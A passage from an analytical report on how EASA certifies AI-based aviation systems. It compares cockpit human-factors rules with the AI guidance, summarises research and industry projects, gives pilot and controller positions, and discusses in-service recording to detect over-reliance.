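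This would blur EASA's distinction between crew error and the system safety assessment, but so does any low assurance level that depends on the pilot. Werner notes that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to carry such operational assumptions into the engineering of the model. Stating the assumption as a number would at least let an assessor check whether the trial supports it.

### The two regimes side by side

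| | CS 25.1302 | AI objectives in Issue 02 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | Flight-deck equipment as trained crews use it, alone and with other equipment | An AI-based system and its work with end users in any aviation domain | Adapted |
| Behaviour assumed | Engineers wrote the rules, so a trained crew can predict what the equipment will do | The system learnt its behaviour from data and can be wrong without any fault | New |
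| Role of explanation | Displays and training let the crew know what the equipment is doing and why | From Level 1B, the system also gives reasons for its results | Aim carried over, method new |
| Division of tasks | The design and the operator's procedures settle it in advance | The applicant describes it as patterns, which can change in real time at Level 2B | New |
| Error model | Errors reasonably expected of qualified crews acting in good faith | The same errors, plus over-reliance and failures of human-AI teamwork | Adapted |
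| Pass mark for human performance | None | None | Carried over |
| Accepted methods | Similarity, design description, analysis, evaluation and test | Anticipated methods for some objectives, including user trials, and none for others | Adapted |
| In-service monitoring | None in the specification itself, though general rules on incident reporting and continuing airworthiness apply | Recording of the system's behaviour and its interaction with users (EXP-09) | New |

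EASA has carried over the lack of a pass mark from cockpit certification more completely than any other feature, but it was less of a problem there. An assessor of conventional equipment can fall back on examining the design, tracing what each mode does and asking whether a pilot could mistake it for another. This helps much less with a trained model, so assessors rely more on trials and on monitoring in service.

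The two regimes may not stay separate. In the terms of reference for its AI rulemaking task, EASA says it intends to amend all related certification specifications and their means of compliance, which could include CS 25.1302. Ryan also reports that the agency is moving towards requirements for specific domains. These would make pass marks easier to set, because a time limit that suits a maintenance engineer would be too long for a pilot on final approach.

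### What research projects found

The European research project HAIKU has produced a longer list of requirements than EASA's. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* sets out 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. They also cover staff competence, well-being and organisational practices, because these can affect whether people notice an AI system's errors. The project applied the requirements to three prototypes: the assistant for startled pilots, one that helps crews choose another airport, and the remote tower assistant. According to the paper, the requirements worked for designs at different stages of maturity and levels of autonomy, and the design teams accepted the approach.

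These trials mainly tested whether the requirements gave the teams new and convincing ideas for their designs, which is a sensible test of a design aid. To show that the requirements make operations safer, researchers would have to compare the errors users make with two versions of a prototype, one designed with the requirements and one without.

SafeTeam, another European project, had aviation authorities review three assistants while engineers were still developing them. The UK authority took the air traffic control and cockpit assistants, and Spain's took the one for drones. SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) describes what they found:

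- The air traffic control tool forecasts how complex the traffic in a sector will become. It had no way to detect model drift, in which forecasts get worse as real traffic departs from the training data, and it seemed to give no measure of uncertainty.
- The cockpit tool uses data from the stretch between 10 and 4 miles from the runway to predict that an Airbus A320's approach will become unstable. It warned the pilots in text but suggested no correction. Pilots in focus groups said they usually recognised an unstable approach anyway and knew what to do.
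- The drone tool maps the risk of a mid-air collision from past traffic. Where it had no data, the map showed an unknown risk, and the reviewers were concerned that users would read this as a low one.

The gaps in the air traffic control tool are missing capabilities, which engineers can add and test. The drone map may mislead people, but a small trial would probably show whether it does. If one operator in four misread it, a trial with 24 operators would almost certainly reveal the problem. The cockpit tool is the hardest to evidence, because an accurate prediction may not change what pilots do. Its developers would have to show that pilots correct an unstable approach earlier, or abandon it more often, with the warning than without it.

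The authorities considered it premature to take a regulatory position on any of the three. Their review ran alongside development, and the developers adopted some of the recommendations, so later versions may have fewer gaps. The review also found that national authorities have no dedicated certification route for an advisory tool that forecasts complexity before controllers handle the traffic. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, the air navigation service provider would validate and approve the tool within its own safety management system. The provider that wants to use the tool would therefore be the first to judge whether its controllers rely on it too much.

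### Industry projects and the first approvals

Companies can explore an AI system with EASA under an Innovation Partnership Contract before they apply for approval. At EASA's AI conference in August 2025, Boeing presented its work on automatic taxiing, and the Lufthansa Group presented a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model (EASA, 2025). Boeing's system is also one of the use cases in Issue 02. Because EASA applied its guidelines only partially to those cases, they can show that individual objectives make sense for a real design, but not that an applicant could meet the whole set.

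The Lufthansa project shows how a system's effect on people can determine what evidence it needs. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that a tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Suppose an engineer checks each of the assistant's suggestions against the maintenance manual, but stops after seeing 200 good ones. The engineer is then relying on the suggestions without verifying them, so the tool could need qualification even though nobody has changed the software.

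The EU's AI Act contains no general ban on large language models in safety-critical systems, although *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* states that it currently rules them out, and EASA has kept working on these models. Assistants like Lufthansa's are therefore not automatically excluded.

The first certified systems will probably do much less than a virtual co-pilot. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expects the first to warn pilots when the aircraft might run off the end of the runway, and the next to detect other aircraft. EASA's September 2026 conference paper mentions no approval of either. For aircraft and air operations, Waller likewise lists traffic detection, visual landing and runway incursion detection, all of which use computer vision.

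These are useful functions, and an overrun warning has to be clear enough for a pilot to act on within seconds. But a system that only detects or predicts something is probably at Level 1A, where the objectives on explanation and teaming don't apply. EASA could approve several such systems without learning whether anyone can meet those objectives.

### What pilots, controllers and manufacturers want

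According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the NPA is meant to help prepare for requirements on AI assistance and human-AI teaming. The consultation was therefore a chance to ask for clearer pass criteria. The main organisations of pilots and controllers have published papers on their general views on AI, but neither paper formally comments on the NPA or Proposed Issue 03.

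The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA take the stricter position in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They say that an AI system should only present options, with the reasons for them and a level of confidence, and that the pilot should choose one and start any action. That would rule out most of Level 2, and with it the objectives that are hardest to prove. They also want AI systems to meet the same certification standard as any other system. For human performance, this is less strict than it sounds, because CS 25.1302 has no pass mark either. They consider "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft and air traffic control, and want processing that people can understand and trace. Taken literally, that would exclude most neural networks.

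ECA and IFALPA also warn that if pilots and AI systems share decisions, unclear responsibility may encourage behaviour meant to shift liability rather than get the best result. For example, a captain might follow doubtful advice because rejecting it would be harder to defend afterwards. Nobody is liable for a crash in a simulator, so simulator trials could underestimate how often crews accept bad advice in service.

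IFATCA, the controllers' federation, proposes in its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) that AI tools be certified as parts of a joint system of people, procedures and equipment. Validation would cover handovers and coordination in the operations room, including when tools have failed or are working poorly. This makes sense because a tool can help one controller while confusing the colleague who takes over. But it also weakens the statistical evidence. If the unit under test is a team of four, 24 controllers provide only six independent trials, and the upper bound after a perfect result rises from 12 to 39 per cent.

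IFATCA would accept extra workload from a new tool only if the tool clearly improved safety and resilience. It also argues that controllers can't reasonably be held fully accountable for errors that come from opaque automation whose design and validation they can't influence. EASA's view that accountability at Level 2 stays as it is today is hard to reconcile with this argument, unless the applicant can show that controllers can catch those errors.

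Manufacturers' comments on the two drafts are not yet public. When the FAA proposed its version of CS 25.1302, Cessna objected to subjective criteria and Garmin objected to the cost of compliance. Both objections are stronger against objectives that have no accepted means of compliance. Still, the industry might not welcome numerical pass marks, because a manufacturer may prefer a vague objective to a number it can't meet.

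### Recording what happens in service

Data recorded in operation may later show some of what trials can't. Under Objective EXP-09, the applicant should provide the means to record, and later retrieve, the data needed to explain how the system behaved and interacted with the end user. EASA wants the recording to cover the whole time the system is operating. The data should be enough to reconstruct the inputs and outputs around any deviation from expected behaviour and to follow trends over longer periods.

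For the diversion assistant, a useful record would contain the model version, its inputs, the ranking, the confidence value, any warnings from the monitors, the displayed text, and what the crew selected and when. Storing the displayed text is important because an explanation method with a random element, such as LIME, could produce a different text if investigators reran the software after an incident. ECA and IFALPA also want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what a system showed its operator.

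How much such records can prove depends on how often people use the system and how often it is wrong. An airline with 500 flights a day makes 1,000 taxi trips a day. If an automatic taxiing system made one wrong decision in every 200 trips, the airline would record 3,000 wrong decisions in 600 days, enough to estimate quite precisely how often pilots intervene. If the same airline had one diversion a day, and the assistant made an unsafe recommendation in one diversion out of 1,000, the airline would see an unsafe recommendation about once in three years. Even 100 such airlines would record only 36 or 37 a year, not many more than the 24 in the simulator trial, and each unsafe recommendation would put a real aircraft at risk.

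Less serious errors can give an earlier warning. Suppose one recommendation in ten is safe but clearly not the best. Ten airlines that pooled their records would log about 365 of these a year. If crews accepted 60 per cent of them in the first year and 75 per cent in the second, the increase would be too large to attribute to chance. The crews might have started to check less, or they might have decided that second best was good enough. The records would show what was on the screen and which button the crew pressed, but somebody would have to ask the pilots whether they had read the reasons.

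Records are also useful only if someone is responsible for acting on them. In its conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. A good answer would include a limit agreed in advance. For example, the applicant could agree to retrain crews if acceptance of second-best advice rose by ten points, and to withdraw the ranking if retraining made no difference. Similarly, medicines regulators approve drugs after trials too small to reveal rare side effects, then watch for those effects in use.

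An earlier version of *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* suggests that incident databases will probably need new categories for events involving AI. It also notes that the American reporting system for aviation incidents protects pilots who report their own mistakes, with a few exceptions, and that this protection might have to change if an AI system automatically reports a deviation first.

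Pilots already agree to routine monitoring of flight data on condition that the data stays confidential and is used only for safety. If AI systems built on such data have commercial value, ECA and IFALPA want compensation for the people who produced the data, in addition to collective consent. Manufacturers may resist paying, but confidentiality is in their interest too. If pilots expected their employer to see every recommendation they rejected, some would probably accept advice they doubted, and the recording would encourage the over-reliance it was meant to detect.
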